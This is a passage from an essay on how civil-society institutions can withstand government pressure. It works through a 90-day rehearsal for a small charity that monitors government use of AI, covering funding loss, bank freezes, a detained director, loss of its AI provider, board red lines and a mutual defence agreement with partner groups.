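A pact also needs a way to decide which members deserve its help. A government may have a legitimate complaint against a university, and the AAUP itself accepts that charges of antisemitism and Islamophobia were not always groundless. If members have to defend each other whatever the facts, the pact could protect misconduct. If each member judges for itself, frightened members will find a reason to stay out. It seems better to let a small outside panel decide, under a rule that all the members accepted before any of them was in trouble.

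### A 90-day test

An institution can find many of its weaknesses by rehearsing an attack. Suppose a charity with 24 staff monitors how its government uses AI. It spends 300,000 a month, gets 40% of its income from one foundation, and keeps 900,000 in reserve at one bank. A single AI company supplies its models and stores its files.

The charity passes the test if it could keep working through 90 days of pressure. That is long enough to seek an emergency court order. Anthropic won one in about a month when it sued the Defense Department. A full ruling may take longer. Harvard waited nearly five months for its first one.

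Someone from a friendly organisation plays the ministry and reveals one event at a time over two days. Staff have to answer with documents that already exist, such as the bank's list of authorised signatories, and not with intentions such as "We would find a lawyer".

| Day | What happens | Result of the first run | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The foundation suspends its grant | Income falls by 120,000 a month, and nobody has planned any cuts | A written plan for running on 60% of normal costs |
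| 5 | The ministry demands all the charity's emails | The charity has no lawyer | A lawyer on retainer and a separate legal reserve |
| 15 | The bank freezes the account | Staff go unpaid | Most of the reserve moves to other banks |
| 30 | Police detain the director | Nobody else can sign contracts or payments | Two named successors with signing powers |
| 45 | The AI company closes the account | Two years of documents disappear | Weekly copies abroad and a model on the charity's own computer |
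| 60 | The ministry offers to end the pressure if the charity delays a report | The board splits 4 to 4 | Written lines that the charity will not cross |
| 75 | The ministry attacks another group, which asks for help | Nobody knows what the charity owes it | A signed defence agreement |

Suppose the charity needs a legal reserve to pay lawyers 80,000 a month for 90 days, or 240,000 in total. Normal operations over the same period cost 900,000, so with no income the charity would need 1.14 million, which is more than it has. If it cuts operations to 180,000 a month, the total falls to 780,000, which its reserve can cover. The charity should therefore set aside 240,000 for lawyers and keep the full 780,000 where the first bank can't freeze it. A determined government could freeze every domestic account, so some of the money might belong abroad. But in a country such as Tunisia, where officials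 treat foreign funding as a threat, money abroad could become an excuse for prosecution.

Whoever holds an institution's duplicate records must be able to use them. For example, a charity can give a partner abroad an encrypted copy of its records and the legal right to publish its finished reports if the charity is out of contact for 30 days. The charity should leave sources' names out of that copy so that the partner can't leak them.

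Named successors should agree to serve before they are needed, and at least one should live outside the country. The institution's bank and lawyer need the successors' names and signatures in advance. The order of succession should be fixed, or the ministry may be able to encourage two rivals to fight over the post.

**The lines the charity will not cross** have to be more specific than Bienen's. It decides never to delay a report in return for money or favours, and never to name a source without a final court order. It publishes both rules so that members and donors can see if it breaks them.

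Fixed lines have a drawback, because giving way is sometimes the right decision. Saitta argues that a vulnerable university may sensibly comply with some government directives to protect scholarships for minority and working-class students. Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, whom the AAUP quotes, thinks universities that feel forced to compromise should be "clear and honest" about the trade-offs. The charity therefore lets six of its eight board members override a line if they publish their reasons within a week. If the board splits 4 to 4, the line now holds and the report comes out on time.

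**The defence agreement** avoids the main faults of the university pacts. The charity and four partners sign it through their boards, which have the authority to spend money. Each pays 40,000 into a joint account straight away, so nobody has to raise it during a crisis. The total of 200,000 would cover a member's lawyers for ten weeks. The members jointly chose three retired judges, who decide within 48 hours whether an attack qualifies. If it does, every member must publicly support the target within a week and help to publish any report that the target can't. The members face the same coordination problem as the American law firms, but each can see that the others have already paid.

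The charity runs the test again six months later with different events, since staff will have prepared for the old ones. This time its partners take part and compare their lists of suppliers. Three of the five use the same bank, and all five store their files with the same cloud company. Each had passed its own test, but one phone call to the cloud company could have cut all five off from their files on the same day.
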